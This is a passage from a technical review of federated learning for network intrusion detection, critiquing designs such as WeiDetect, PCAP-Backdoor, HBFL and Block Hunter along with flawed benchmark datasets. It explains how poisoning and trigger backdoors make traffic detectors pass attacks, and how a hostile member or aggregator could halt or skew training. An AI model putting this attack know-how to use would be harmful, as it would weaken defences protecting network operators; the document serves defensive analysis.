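Suppose a perfect detector is tested on 10,000 flows, of which 1,000 are attacks, including 50 from one botnet. If a backdoor makes the detector miss that botnet, its detection rate for the botnet falls to zero, but its overall detection rate falls only to 95% and its accuracy to 99.5%. The 2020 experiment's "main task accuracy" covered benign traffic only, so missed attacks could not have lowered it.

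A neural network's output can change for one narrow kind of input and stay the same for others, particularly when the honest participants have no such input in their data. In the DÏoT experiment, clean gateways never saw Mirai traffic, so their training did not correct the change.

In *WeiDetect*, Sameera, Vinod and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in a detector trained on non-IID data by 20 participants, three of them malicious. In one test on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of network attacks, the malicious participants flipped labels of one class and the aggregator used Krum. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 50%, recall for that class fell from about 86% to about 14%. The model's F1 score only fell from 93.5% to 93.3%, so an operator who watched only F1 would not have noticed the drop in recall.

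They also ran attacks that altered the features of training examples but not their labels. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for one such attack, in which the attackers altered 10% of their examples of a single class.

| Aggregation | CIC-Darknet2020 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.8 | 94.2 |
| Federated averaging | 76.0 | 91.8 |
| Krum | 75.5 | 92.7 |
| Median | 74.8 | 87.6 |
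| Trimmed mean | 77.5 | 88.8 |
| FLAME | 84.9 | 93.2 |
| WeiDetect | 87.0 | 93.3 |

On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the median and trimmed mean scored lower than plain averaging under the same attack. This fits the worry about honest outliers, since both rules discard much of what an unusual participant contributes.

The most dramatic result was on CIC-Darknet2020. Recall for the targeted class fell from 76.1% to 3.6% with federated averaging, but only to 74.6% with WeiDetect. The classes in that dataset are types of traffic, such as Tor and VPN connections, so the result is more about a traffic classifier than an attack detector.

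In each round of WeiDetect, the server tests every participant's model on its own validation set, fits a Weibull distribution to the F1 scores, and keeps a fixed number of models with the highest cumulative probabilities under that distribution. Because cumulative probability always rises with the score, the server would keep the same models in the published algorithm if it ranked them by F1 score alone. The benefit therefore seems to come from the validation set rather than the Weibull fit.

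The validation set is therefore critical. Someone trustworthy has to hold it, which brings back the central party that many blockchain designs are meant to remove. The set also has to contain the traffic that the attacker is targeting. A model with a backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger could score as well as one without a backdoor.

### Poisoning with correctly labelled traffic

Careful labelling may not help either. *PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) assumes that the attacker can supply only correctly labelled benign traffic and that the defender gets all its attack examples from trusted sources. The attacker adds extra packets to some of the benign traffic from one device, and the model learns to associate this pattern, the trigger, with harmless traffic. When the attacker later adds the same pattern to malicious traffic, the model tends to classify it as benign.

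Chathoth and Lee say an attacker needs to poison no more than 1% of the training set, but their main table uses 2%. At that level, between 72% and 98% of triggered attacks got past the detector in all but one of the tests, which covered industrial control traffic and household devices. The exception was Mirai, at 39%, perhaps because each device contributed few packets to that dataset. In a comparison of several detectors on one of the datasets, all remained at least 99% accurate on traffic without the trigger.

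For comparison, an attacker who flipped labels had to change between 15% and 80% of them to get every attack through. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the backdoor never quite got every attack through. A standard check that looks for separate clusters in the network's internal activity failed to isolate the triggered traffic.

All of this training used one central dataset. The 1% figure shows that a participant could poison its own model with very little altered traffic, none of it mislabelled. It does not show that 1% of participants could plant such a backdoor in a federation, where averaging could dilute the effect, much as the attack on DÏoT weakened when few gateways were affected.

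### When the participants' trees vote

Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *BRFID*. They divided CICIDS2017 among three participants, one of which flipped 0%, 20%, 40% or 60% of its labels. Even with no defence, the combined model's accuracy stayed between 99.94% and 99.96%, while the accuracy of the attacker's own model fell from 99.96% to 84.33%.

The paper's results table is labelled "FedAvg", but the experiment did not average any parameters, so averaging cannot have absorbed the attack. Each participant trained a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees that vote on every flow, and the server combined all the trees into one forest of 300. Even if all 100 poisoned trees classify a flood as benign, the other 200 can outvote them, and the poisoned trees cannot change the honest ones.

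Averaging gives no such protection. If two honest participants send 1.0 for a parameter and a third sends −4, the shared value is about −0.67. Averaging leaves no separate honest models to outvote the bad one, and the honest participants begin the next round from the damaged model. Muallem and colleagues attribute the stability to their way of combining trees. They expect federated averaging to do worse but have not yet tested it.

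Voting has the same difficulty with unusual participants as the median. In the experiment, every participant had some examples of each type of attack. But if only one of the three had examples of floods, its 100 trees might be the only ones to recognise a flood, and the other 200 would outvote them.

The experiment was also a single run of random label flipping, a crude attack. It measured overall accuracy and F1 rather than detection of each attack. Muallem and colleagues suggest that a server could identify the attacker by its model's poor accuracy. That would have worked with 60% of labels flipped and probably with 40%, where the attacker's accuracy was 97.65%. With 20% flipped, its accuracy was still 99.82%. A backdoor might not noticeably lower accuracy.

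In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested averaging with ten participants that trained a small neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The attackers poisoned their training data with a trigger and also distorted their updates. With one hostile participant, the averaged model passed 84% of triggered attacks as benign. Two defences that compare participants' updates or models with a trusted reference reduced that share to 67% and 49%.

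The results depended heavily on the strength of the trigger. With a weak trigger, the better defence let through 10% of triggered attacks, compared with 40% under averaging. With a strong one, none of the defences helped on two of the three datasets, but on the third they cut the rate from almost 100% to between 40% and 59%. These results vary considerably between runs and cover only one kind of trigger and one kind of network.

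In a separate test, Tusar and Sazid gave the server the attacker's exact trigger so that it could check how each model responded. The attack's success rate fell from 49% to 12%. They argue that many of the good results published for such defences depend on knowing the trigger, which an operator normally would not.

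## Organisations as clusters: the HBFL design

In most of those experiments a single server combined the updates, and competing companies may not agree on who should run it. Sarhan, Lo and colleagues (2022) proposed hierarchical blockchain-based federated learning (*HBFL*), a two-stage design for networks of connected devices such as sensors and appliances. Each organisation averages the updates from its own devices on its own premises, and a smart contract on a permissioned blockchain then averages the organisations' results.

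### Two layers of averaging

The devices, which the paper calls endpoints, train on their own traffic and send their parameters to a server inside the organisation, the combiner. Suppose each endpoint $e$ of combiner $k$ sends parameters $w^e$ with weight $y_e$. The combiner adds up the weighted parameters of all its endpoints and divides by $y_k$:

$$l^k = \frac{1}{y_k} \sum_{e} y_e\, w^e .$$

It can repeat this for several local rounds before it sends a result to the top level. There the smart contract, in the role of reducer, combines the results of all $K$ organisations:

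$$g = \frac{m_1 l^1 + m_2 l^2 + \dots + m_K l^K}{m} .$$

The combiners then pass the new shared model $g$ down to the endpoints, which use it to detect attacks.

Both formulas look like federated averaging, but the weights are different. The paper defines $y_k$ as the number of endpoints connected to the combiner and $m$ as the number of combiners, so the weights do not depend on the number of training examples. The definitions of $y_e$ and $m_k$ are loose, but the most natural reading is that all endpoints have equal weight within their organisation and all organisations have equal weight at the top level.

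Suppose organisation A has two endpoints, which send 0.2 and 0.4 for some parameter, and organisation B has eight, whose values average 0.8. The combiners average each organisation's values to get 0.3 and 0.8, and the contract averages those two results to get 0.55. A flat average over all ten endpoints would be 0.70. Each of A's endpoints has four times as much influence on the contract's result as each of B's.

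Equal weights remove the incentive to overstate the number of training examples. But a company that gets two subsidiaries admitted as separate members doubles its weight, so whoever controls admission influences how much weight each company has.

The ledger stores each organisation's parameters in full. This is practical here because the detector has just under 2,000 parameters, with 39 input features and layers of 32, 16, 8, 4 and 1 neurons.

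### What the contract can observe

The contract uses a few kinds of message to run each round. They start a task, wait for others to finish, record the end of a task and check it against the agreed rules. The contract selects the active organisations and starts their combiners. Each combiner picks endpoints, waits for their updates, averages them and uploads the result. The contract waits for the selected combiners, computes the top-level average and sends it back.

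It therefore receives one set of parameters per organisation and a series of status reports. These can show that an admitted organisation sent particular parameters at the right stage of the process. Other nodes can recompute the top-level average because the inputs are on the ledger.

The contract never receives the endpoints' updates, so it can't check whether a combiner averaged them correctly, left some out or invented them. The combiner itself reports when its task is finished. Sarhan and colleagues acknowledge that the contract does not monitor endpoints, and consider this fair because organisations often have their own systems for spotting faulty devices. However, this makes the combiner the contract's only source of information about what happened among its endpoints, and a hostile combiner could replace its organisation's whole contribution (a later section covers experiments on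 this).

### The case for a combiner in each organisation

The first argument for the design is privacy. Individual updates can reveal training data, but here they stay within the organisation that already has the data, and only their average leaves. Sarhan and colleagues argue that this removes the need to add noise, which can lower accuracy.

The average hides less when fewer endpoints contribute to it, and a combiner with one endpoint forwards that endpoint's update unchanged. In a federation of two organisations, the top-level average adds no further protection, because with equal weights organisation 1 can recover organisation 2's contribution from the shared model by computing $l^2 = 2g - l^1$.

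The HBFL paper also argues that no organisation has to trust another to run the global server. This follows from the design as long as independent parties run the nodes. During an outage at the top level, endpoints can keep using their own combiner's model. Combiners also reduce traffic to the cloud, since most exchanges happen inside the organisation.

The last argument is that bad contributions can be traced and contained. An upload can be traced only as far as the organisation whose certificate is attached to it. To find the device responsible, an investigator would need the organisation's internal logs, which the ledger does not protect.

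The claim about containment is weaker. Suppose each of two organisations has ten endpoints, and one endpoint sends a value 10 too low. Its organisation's average falls by 1 and the shared value by 0.5. The shared value would fall by the same amount if a single server averaged all 20 endpoints. The combiner contains the damage only if it detects and discards the bad update, and its published algorithm has no step for this.

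### What the experiment compared

The experiment simulated two organisations with two endpoints each. All the traffic came from one dataset, NF-BoT-IoT-v2, introduced in *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets* (Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann, 2021). It consists of recordings from a laboratory network converted into NetFlow records, which are standard traffic summaries that most routers can produce.

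Organisation 1 had benign traffic, distributed denial of service (DDoS) attacks and reconnaissance (probing a network for information). Organisation 2 had benign traffic, denial of service attacks from single sources (DoS) and theft (data theft and keystroke recording). The endpoints trained for ten rounds, with ten passes over the data in each.

The researchers compared HBFL's model, which trained on both organisations' traffic, with a model trained on one organisation's traffic and tested on the other's attacks. The table gives percentages after the tenth round.

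| Attack | Detection rate, trained on the other organisation only | Detection rate, HBFL | False alarm rate, trained on the other organisation only | False alarm rate, HBFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 93.15 | 99.96 | 1.62 | 0.11 |
| Theft | 27.90 | 98.63 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| DDoS | 98.10 | 98.37 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Reconnaissance | 44.09 | 90.46 | 5.75 | 0.05 |

The comparison models were not trained on any examples of the attack they were tested on. They still detected most of the denial-of-service traffic, because each had been trained on the other variety of it. The large gains are for theft and reconnaissance, which nothing in the other organisation's data closely resembled. The gains come from wider coverage in the training data, which any method that let the model learn from both organisations could have supplied, with or without a ledger.

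An earlier scheme from the same group supports this reading. Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021), in *A Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Scheme based on Federated Learning*, used an ordinary server and no blockchain. Their two organisations had different datasets, NF-BoT-IoT-v2 and NF-UNSW-NB15-v2. A small neural network trained only on the first detected 4.2% of the attacks in the second. With federated training it detected 94.8%, and with all the data in one place, 99.4%. (The exact gain is uncertain. The federated accuracy figures do not fit the rates printed beside them, and a breakdown by type of attack puts the average at about 85%.)

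The HBFL experiment lacks that pooled-data baseline. It also lacks the most informative one, in which the same four endpoints train through an ordinary server. Without it, the experiment does not support the paper's conclusion that the added privacy and security mechanisms leave accuracy unaffected. The researchers also did not test each organisation's own model on the attacks it had trained on, which would have shown whether joining makes a member worse at detecting those attacks. HBFL's model had trained on all four kinds of attack, so the results do not show how it would handle a fifth.

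*Blockchain-Assisted Cross-silo Graph Federated Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of a design with and without a blockchain. Regional coordinators each train a model with the organisations in their area and compete to have it recorded on the chain. On three datasets, including BoT-IoT, the blockchain version was 1.6 to 2.1 percentage points more accurate. The researchers credit the competition, in which a coordinator's standing depends on how its model scores on a test set, but a central server could run the same competition. Someone trusted must also keep the test set, as in WeiDetect.

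### Security claims without an attack

Sarhan and colleagues say that HBFL defends against poisoning and against free riders, members who take the shared model without contributing honest training. Both defences depend on the contract's monitoring function, which is supposed to scan each organisation's parameters for anomalies and discard suspicious ones before averaging. They don't specify how it would do this. They mention k-means clustering, which groups updates by their distance from one another, as one possibility, but leave both this and checks by the combiners to future work.

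The experiment had no attacker, so it provides no evidence that these defences work, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Nguyen and colleagues got past a clustering defence just by mixing in less malware traffic. In a federation of two, a distance check could show that the two points are some way apart, but not which one is wrong. The points should be apart anyway, because the two organisations have seen different attacks.

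The ledger is also untested. The paper reports no block times, transaction costs or number of nodes. It does not name a blockchain platform or consensus protocol, so the number of malicious nodes HBFL could tolerate is unknown.

### How one member could stop the training

The paper gives two accounts of what happens when the contract finds an adversary. In one, the contract discards the bad parameters and presumably continues with the rest. In the other, it ends the whole process by not starting the next task.

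The second lets any member shut the system down. A malicious organisation, or an intruder with its key, could upload extremely large parameters to trigger the contract's anomaly check. This is much easier than planting a backdoor, because the attacker wants the upload to be detected. A better anomaly check would only make this attack more reliable. An honest organisation could also cause a shutdown by accident, after an unusual attack has made its update look anomalous.

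A combiner may also be able to stall a round by not responding. In the published algorithm, the contract waits without a time limit until every selected combiner has finished, so one that crashes, or pretends to, can hold up the round indefinitely. Elsewhere the paper describes waiting for a "required number" of healthy contributions, which would avoid this if the number were smaller than the full membership.

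One advantage of stopping is that a halted process cannot release a poisoned model. Existing detectors keep working and organisations can still train locally, but they lose the benefit of each other's experience, which in this experiment raised theft detection by about 70 percentage points. The ledger would show which member caused the halt, and the others could exclude that member from the next run. But if an intruder had used that member's key, they would be excluding the victim, and the intruder could move on to another member's key.

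A more robust contract would skip a rejected update, set a deadline, and proceed once enough other updates had arrived. But if the only organisation with examples of theft misses the deadline, the round goes ahead without its update, and the model may get worse at detecting theft.

### A dataset made almost entirely of attacks

NF-BoT-IoT-v2 contains 37,763,497 flows, of which 37,628,460, or 99.64%, are attacks. On the raw data, a detector that raised an alarm for every flow would score 99.64% accuracy and an F1 of 0.998, but it would be useless because its false alarm rate would be 100%. The dataset has only 2,431 theft flows, so a detector that missed all of them would lose less than 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. In their paper on the dataset, Sarhan and colleagues say that such a mix in its parent dataset, BoT-IoT, is not realistic network behaviour.

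The HBFL paper doesn't describe the mix in its test sets, but its own results give it away. If a share $p$ of the test flows are attacks, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then accuracy is $a = p\,d + (1-p)(1-f)$, and so

$$p = \frac{1 - f - a}{1 - f - d} .$$

For theft in the comparison test, accuracy was 63.88%, which gives $p = 0.3596 / 0.7194$, or 50%. The other three comparison tests also give 50%, so all four were balanced, and the trivial alarm would have scored only 50% accuracy on them.

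For HBFL's model, attacks again work out to roughly half of the data in the two denial-of-service tests, but only about 3% in the theft test and about 11% in the reconnaissance test. This difference undermines the paper's comparisons of accuracy and F1. The paper reports accuracy on theft rising from 63.88% to 99.84%, but the comparison model's detection and false alarm rates would have given it an accuracy of about 97.7% on a test set with 3% theft. Those rates do not depend on the mix of attacks and normal traffic, so they are safer to compare.

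Even those figures are sometimes based on small samples. A balanced theft test could have had at most 2,431 benign flows, so the false alarm rate of 0.16% means at most four false alarms.

Most traffic on a real network is benign. If HBFL's rates carried over to a day with a million benign flows and 100 theft flows, the detector would catch about 99 of the thefts and raise 1,200 false alarms, so only one alarm in 13 would be real.

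The task may also be easy. Sarhan and colleagues trained a standard tree-based classifier centrally on the same dataset, and its accuracy rounded to 100.00%, with 0.26% false alarms. Because both HBFL organisations come from one laboratory network, their benign traffic is probably more alike than that of two real companies. In the earlier scheme, where each organisation had its own dataset, the federated model raised false alarms on 4.7% of benign flows in NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, compared with 0.7% when the data were pooled.

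Each HBFL endpoint scaled its features to between 0 and 1 using its own minimum and maximum. This would cause trouble outside the laboratory because the shared model would receive different inputs for the same traffic. If the largest flow at one endpoint has 1,000 packets and the largest at another has 10,000, a flow of 500 packets becomes roughly 0.5 at the first and 0.05 at the second.

### Errors in the CIC datasets

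Many other experiments in this field, including several described above, use CICIDS2017 or its successor CSE-CIC-IDS2018, both from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. These datasets have a more ordinary balance of traffic, but some of their flows and labels are wrong.

Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) examined CICIDS2017 by hand in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*. They found an error in CICFlowMeter, the tool that turned packets into flows. Each side of a TCP connection sends a FIN packet when it has finished, but the tool ended the flow at the first one. The leftover packets became a separate flow with the same label. Such fragments make up 25.9% of the dataset.

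The labels were also flawed because the creators assigned them by address and time, so any connection between attacker and victim during an attack counted as malicious, even if it failed and carried no data. Two thirds of the botnet's connections were rejected attempts of this kind. A classifier trained on the original data learned to recognise failed connections instead of botnet traffic. Hulk, one of the denial-of-service tools, was also misconfigured. It was supposed to hold connections open but sent requests for the server to close them.

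Engelen and colleagues repaired the tool and rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic. A random forest's F1 score for the botnet then rose from 0.60 to 0.99. Its overall accuracy was 0.99 both before and after, so nobody could have detected the faulty data from that score alone.

Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, found further errors in both CIC datasets, from how the attacks were run to the documentation, and concluded that these errors cast doubt on the findings of many publications. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports flaws in the labels and the packet capture. None of this work covers NF-BoT-IoT-v2, which came from a different tool.

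Corrected versions of both datasets now exist (*Network Intrusion Datasets*, 2025), but they contain very few examples of some kinds of attack. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) started from the corrected CICIDS2017 and removed duplicates and flows with conflicting labels, which left 1,432,904 benign flows but only 736 botnet flows and 104 web attack flows. The test set has 32 web attack flows, so detecting or missing one changes the detection rate for web attacks by about three percentage points.

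Even clean data can be too easy to classify. *Castles Built on Sand* (D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector that makes one comparison per feature, such as whether the average packet exceeds a certain size, and averages the results. On a cleaned collection of CIC datasets, it caught 94.8% of botnet flows, and 99.6% of its botnet alarms were real. It did less well on web attacks and barely better than chance on infiltration, so not every attack in the collection is easy to detect. But a high botnet score on these data is weak evidence for an elaborate design.

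Flood (2025) argues in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* that splitting one dataset into training and test flows, as the HBFL experiment did, cannot show that a detector generalises in any meaningful way. A different network is a much harder test for a detector. The earlier scheme by Sarhan and colleagues had a 4.2% detection rate in such a test, although the attacks also differed.

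## Elected cluster heads: the Block Hunter design

HBFL uses a blockchain to coordinate training and do part of the averaging, whereas *Block Hunter* (Yazdinejad, Dehghantanha and colleagues, 2022) uses federated learning to protect a blockchain that smart factories already share. The detector looks for malicious activity on that chain and in the factories' own data. Nearby factories form clusters, and one factory in each cluster acts as the head.

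### The blockchain as the system to protect

Blockchains come under attack too. Yazdinejad and colleagues cite the theft of more than $5 million from Ethereum Classic, a public cryptocurrency network, in August 2020. In a factory network, a participant could submit a transaction with a hidden message meant to disrupt a particular node, or a fake block containing stolen or malicious transactions. Attackers can also exploit forks, the competing branches that form when nodes disagree about the state of the chain.

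Each factory trains a local model on its device data, features of past forks, and the number and type of past malicious transactions. A parameter server, an ordinary central aggregator, combines the local models by federated averaging, so data from an attack on one factory can help the others recognise the next attack.

Only the data and the training are decentralised in Block Hunter, although Yazdinejad and colleagues apply the term to the whole system. If the parameter server fails, the factories get no new shared models, however many nodes the blockchain has. They also have to trust whoever runs the server to average their updates honestly. Block Hunter therefore lacks the benefits that the HBFL paper attributes to removing the central party. It also lacks the benefits of an audit trail, because the paper describes no step that writes model updates to the chain. Without such a step, nobody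 could use the ledger to trace a bad update, recompute an average or restore an earlier model.

The training algorithm includes a line for homomorphic encryption, which can let a server add up encrypted updates without reading them. The paper doesn't explain who would hold the keys.

An attacker who rewrote the blockchain could also rewrite any model record stored on it. Block Hunter avoids this by keeping the model off the chain, so the attacker would still have to break into the parameter server to change the model directly. They could, however, influence the data that factories train on.

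*Robust and Lightweight Federated Learning for NB-IoT Security* describes a design for low-power cellular devices in which a central server checks the hash of every update against a blockchain ledger before using the update. The paper acknowledges that this check does not prevent poisoning, which it leaves to a separate reputation system. Block Hunter's ledger does not provide this check, because it holds the factories' transactions rather than their updates.

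### Grouping factories by distance

The clustering algorithm takes a chosen number of clusters, $K$, and the locations of the factories and their devices. It calculates distances and merges neighbours into clusters. The published formula defines distance as the square root of the sum of $s^2 d^2$ over all pairs, where $s$ is the gap between factories and $d$ is the gap between devices for each pair.

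This distance formula is probably a mistake. Euclidean distance adds the squared differences, while this formula multiplies them. With a gap of 3 between factories and 4 between devices, a single term gives 12 instead of the usual 5. If either gap is zero, the term is zero, however large the other is. The sum also runs over all pairs, although the result is meant to describe only one pair. Anyone rebuilding the system would have to guess what the researchers computed.

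Grouping factories by location can shorten network paths, but it does not account for differences in their data. Yazdinejad and colleagues assume that all factories in a cluster work the same way.

Other designs group participants by characteristics that affect training. Izadi and Ahmadi (2026), in *Lightweight Cluster-Based Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in Heterogeneous IoT Networks*, group devices with similar processors, memory and bandwidth. This grouping and a small neural network together made training 2.47 times faster than conventional federated learning, with about 99% accuracy on two attack datasets. *TrustHFL*, by Zhou, Chen and colleagues, groups clients that train at similar speeds but have different data, so that each group trains on a wider range of examples. It needed 65.54% less time on average than classical methods to reach the same accuracy. Smart contracts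 on a blockchain assign the groups and control access.

### Choosing a head by capacity

A cluster head in Block Hunter has extra duties such as mining (creating new blocks). Yazdinejad and colleagues mention energy, memory and computing power as considerations, but they give no formula for weighing these, no rule for how often the head changes, and no election step in either of their algorithms. They also don't describe heads averaging the models in their clusters, so the head seems to have a role in the blockchain but not in the training.

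All three criteria measure capacity. Capacity matters because a head that ran out of power or memory could hold up its whole cluster. But a dishonest factory can also have a powerful computer, and an attacker could buy one to win the role. If one of ten factories in a cluster is hostile, it leads a tenth of the rounds on average when the head is drawn at random, but every round when the most powerful machine always leads and the hostile factory owns it.

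TrustHFL draws its edge aggregators at random. In Izadi and Ahmadi's design, one member device serves temporarily as head, but they don't specify how the cluster chooses it. Their heads do average the cluster's models, and a central server then merges the results.

### Choosing a head by reputation

Another option is to choose heads by their past behaviour, as some wireless networks already do. The review *Malicious node aware wireless multi hop networks* (2025) describes schemes that pick the most trusted node, or the one with the most trust and remaining energy.

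Shrestha (2026), in *Trust-Based Incentive Mechanisms in Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning Systems*, applies the idea to cluster aggregators. At the start of each round, the node with the highest trust score becomes the aggregator. The score is based on accuracy, consistency, data quality and how often the node takes part. The proposal is theoretical and has no experiments. A coordinator calculates the scores off-chain, so the participants still have to trust a central party.

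Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, warn that always picking the top scorer would let one participant monopolise the role. They hold a lottery instead, for a single leader of the whole network. Small committees of peers judge each update, and a participant's reputation rises when they accept its update and falls when they reject it. If $R_i$ is the reputation of participant $i$, its chance of leading is

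$$P(i) = \frac{R_i}{\sum_n R_n} .$$

If four participants have a reputation of 0.9 and a fifth has 0.4, the fifth leads 0.4 / 4.0 = 10% of the rounds, compared with 20% in an equal draw. The winner publishes a cryptographic proof that the draw was fair.

Abed and colleagues tested their design against five poisoning attacks. With non-IID data, its precision in identifying malicious participants was 106% higher than that of existing frameworks. The tests used medical images, so this result may not transfer to attack detection. The attacks on the protocol itself were dishonest voting and free riding, and none involved a leader that published a false average, so the tests support the reputation scores more than the choice of leader. The proof that the leader was drawn fairly would not expose a false average. Each block contains hashes and summary figures but no model parameters, so the other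 participants could not recompute the average from the chain alone.

Reputation scores also take time to become informative. In a test of *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) with 1,000 nodes, a fifth of them unreliable, the scores of reliable and unreliable nodes separated clearly only after about 50 rounds. Until then, weighting updates by reputation worked about as well as ordinary averaging.

A patient attacker can exploit the delay. *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow* (2025) reports an experiment with 85 honest and 15 malicious participants, in which both groups gained reputation equally until the eighth round. Some malicious participants then lost reputation sharply, but the system missed some attacks made at random times, and a few attackers temporarily recovered their reputation. A head chosen for its good record could therefore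 be an attacker that has not yet attacked.

### What the simulation measured

Yazdinejad and colleagues simulated a network of 5,000 devices and up to 50 clusters on one desktop computer, using a Bitcoin simulator and a module for 5G connections. They repeated the simulation 20 times and compared the results with those of a network without clusters.

The clustered network used less bandwidth and processed more transactions per second, but the paper shows this only in charts. Throughput also rose as the number of miners grew from 16 to 256, which the researchers attribute to easier consensus. This is surprising because Bitcoin adjusts mining difficulty to keep the time between blocks roughly constant, so adding miners should not by itself raise throughput.

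These measurements cover the movement of blocks and transactions but not the traffic from model updates, and the researchers did not compare detection with and without clusters. The evidence for clustering is therefore about running the blockchain more efficiently.

The Block Hunter experiments tested five detection methods on about 30 million Bitcoin transactions, the history of Ethereum Classic, and two industrial datasets, from a gas pipeline and a water treatment system. The most accurate on all four datasets was a neural encoder-decoder, which works like the autoencoder in the MultiChain experiment. It reached 96.7% accuracy on Bitcoin, 97.8% on Ethereum Classic, 99.1% on the pipeline and 98.8% on water treatment. None of the datasets comes from an industrial network that uses a blockchain, which is the setting the system was designed for.

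In a further test, the encoder-decoder looked for a handful of anomalies during 100 seconds of transactions. The table shows how many it found.

| Clusters | Up to 35 transactions per second | Up to 70 transactions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
| 40 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 50 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The system found all ten anomalies at the lower rate and 11 of 13 at the higher one. So the claim in *Block Hunter* that it works "perfectly" as transactions and clusters increase is not quite true, although two misses are too few to show that the heavier load caused them. The paper doesn't describe the anomalies or report false alarms for this test. At 70 transactions per second, a run contains up to 7,000 transactions, so a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 70 false alarms alongside four real ones.

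### F1 scores that cannot be right

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it must lie between them, but the F1 reported for the Bitcoin data often falls outside that range. The last column below gives the F1 calculated from the reported precision and recall. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Reported F1 | Recalculated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
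| Encoder-decoder | 96.7 | 70.4 | 80.2 | 62.5 | 75.0 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 82.4 | 55.5 | 66.1 | 78.0 | 60.3 |
| K-means | 87.6 | 55.2 | 89.5 | 65.2 | 68.3 |
| Principal component analysis | 89.4 | 64.2 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 69.7 |
| Isolation forest | 95.3 | 65.1 | 75.0 | 61.2 | 69.7 |

The paper reports an F1 of 78 for the cluster-based outlier factor, which flags records far from the large groups in the data. This score is higher than both the method's precision and its recall, which give an F1 of 2 × 55.5 × 66.1 / (55.5 + 66.1) = 60.3. None of the five reported F1 scores matches its recalculated value. The Ethereum Classic results have the same problem, as do most of those for the industrial data.

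The paper prints the same formula, TP / (TP + FP), for both precision and recall. This must be a misprint, because the two columns would otherwise be identical. Averaging over classes is a more promising explanation for the F1 discrepancies, but it works only for the scores that are too low. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) proves that the average of the classes' F1 scores cannot exceed the harmonic mean of their average precision and recall, so averaging cannot explain the score of 78.

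The other columns do not fit together well either. If $a$ is accuracy, $q$ precision and $r$ recall, the share of anomalies in the test data is

$$p = \frac{1 - a}{(1 - r) + r(1 - q)/q} .$$

This gives 6.2% for the encoder-decoder and 20.3% for the cluster-based outlier factor, although both rows are supposed to describe the same dataset. Different test samples or averaging might explain the gap, but the paper describes neither.

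Readers can't fix the table by recalculating F1, because the error may be in the precision or recall. The error also affects which method looks best, since the cluster-based outlier factor has the highest reported F1 of the five but the lowest accuracy, while the encoder-decoder has the highest accuracy but the second-lowest F1. Even if the accuracy figures are correct, they are less impressive than they look, because with 6.2% anomalies, a detector that labelled every transaction normal would be 93.8% accurate, compared with 96.7% for the encoder-decoder.

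### Attackers who also train the model

Yazdinejad and colleagues' one-sentence threat model covers any attack by someone who can add to the blockchain, including the fake transactions and blocks described above. They mention in their introduction that attackers can poison training data, but they did not test poisoned updates or dishonest cluster heads.

This is a serious omission, because a factory that puts malicious transactions on the chain may also be training the detector. It could include those transactions as normal activity in its training data, so that the shared model learns to accept them, as happened with malware traffic in DÏoT. The blockchain is public so that any factory can join, and the paper sets no separate conditions for joining the training.

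A University of Guelph notice of Yazdinejad's doctoral defence lists threat hunting on industrial blockchains and protection against poisoning as separate components of the thesis. Anyone who deployed Block Hunter as published would have to add the protection against poisoning themselves.

A dishonest head could also interfere with the detector's input. As a miner, it could leave transactions out of the blocks it creates, so other factories would get the evidence late or not at all. If heads also combined their clusters' models, as in Izadi and Ahmadi's design, a dishonest head could tamper with those models too. The next section covers experiments on this.

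## When the cluster aggregator is hostile: experiments on hierarchical learning

A cluster aggregator receives every update from its group and passes on a single result. The next level up receives only that result, as HBFL's smart contract does from each of its combiners. A robust rule such as the median gives no protection if the aggregator that is supposed to apply it is hostile. *EIFL* (2026), which proposes a protocol for untrusted servers, notes that existing robust schemes assume a reliable aggregator.

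### What a cluster aggregator can do

Suppose the ledger stores each cluster's result, signed by its aggregator, and nothing about individual members. The table lists five things a hostile aggregator could do.

| Action | Would the ledger expose it? |
|---|---|
| Replace the cluster's result with invented parameters | No. The invented parameters carry a valid signature, and the ledger has no member updates to compare them with. |
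| Drop some members or change their weights | No. The result looks like the average of a slightly different group. |
| Overstate how many devices or examples it represents | Only if it claims more devices than a separate list of admitted members contains. A false count of training examples would go unnoticed. |
| Send its members a different model from the shared one | Yes, if members can read the ledger and recompute the shared model or look up its hash. No, for models that circulate only inside the cluster between top-level rounds. |
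| Read its members' updates | No. Reading leaves no trace. |

A hostile aggregator gains influence by overstating its cluster's number of training examples when the next level weights clusters by that number, as in federated averaging. If three clusters have 10,000 flows each and one aggregator reports 80,000, its cluster's weight rises from a third to 80%.

Sending out a different model can also help the aggregator reconstruct its members' training records.

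The ledger prevents some forms of cheating. An aggregator can't report different results to different nodes or later deny what it reported.

### Thirty devices in three clusters

Hostile devices can also take over a cluster whose aggregator is honest. According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), a median of $n$ values tolerates $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor - 1$ bad values, which is 14 out of 30 but only 4 out of 10.

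Suppose thirty devices each send a value for one parameter. Honest devices send 1.0 and hostile ones send −5. A flat system takes the median of all thirty values. A hierarchy takes the median within each of three clusters of ten, and then the median of the three results.

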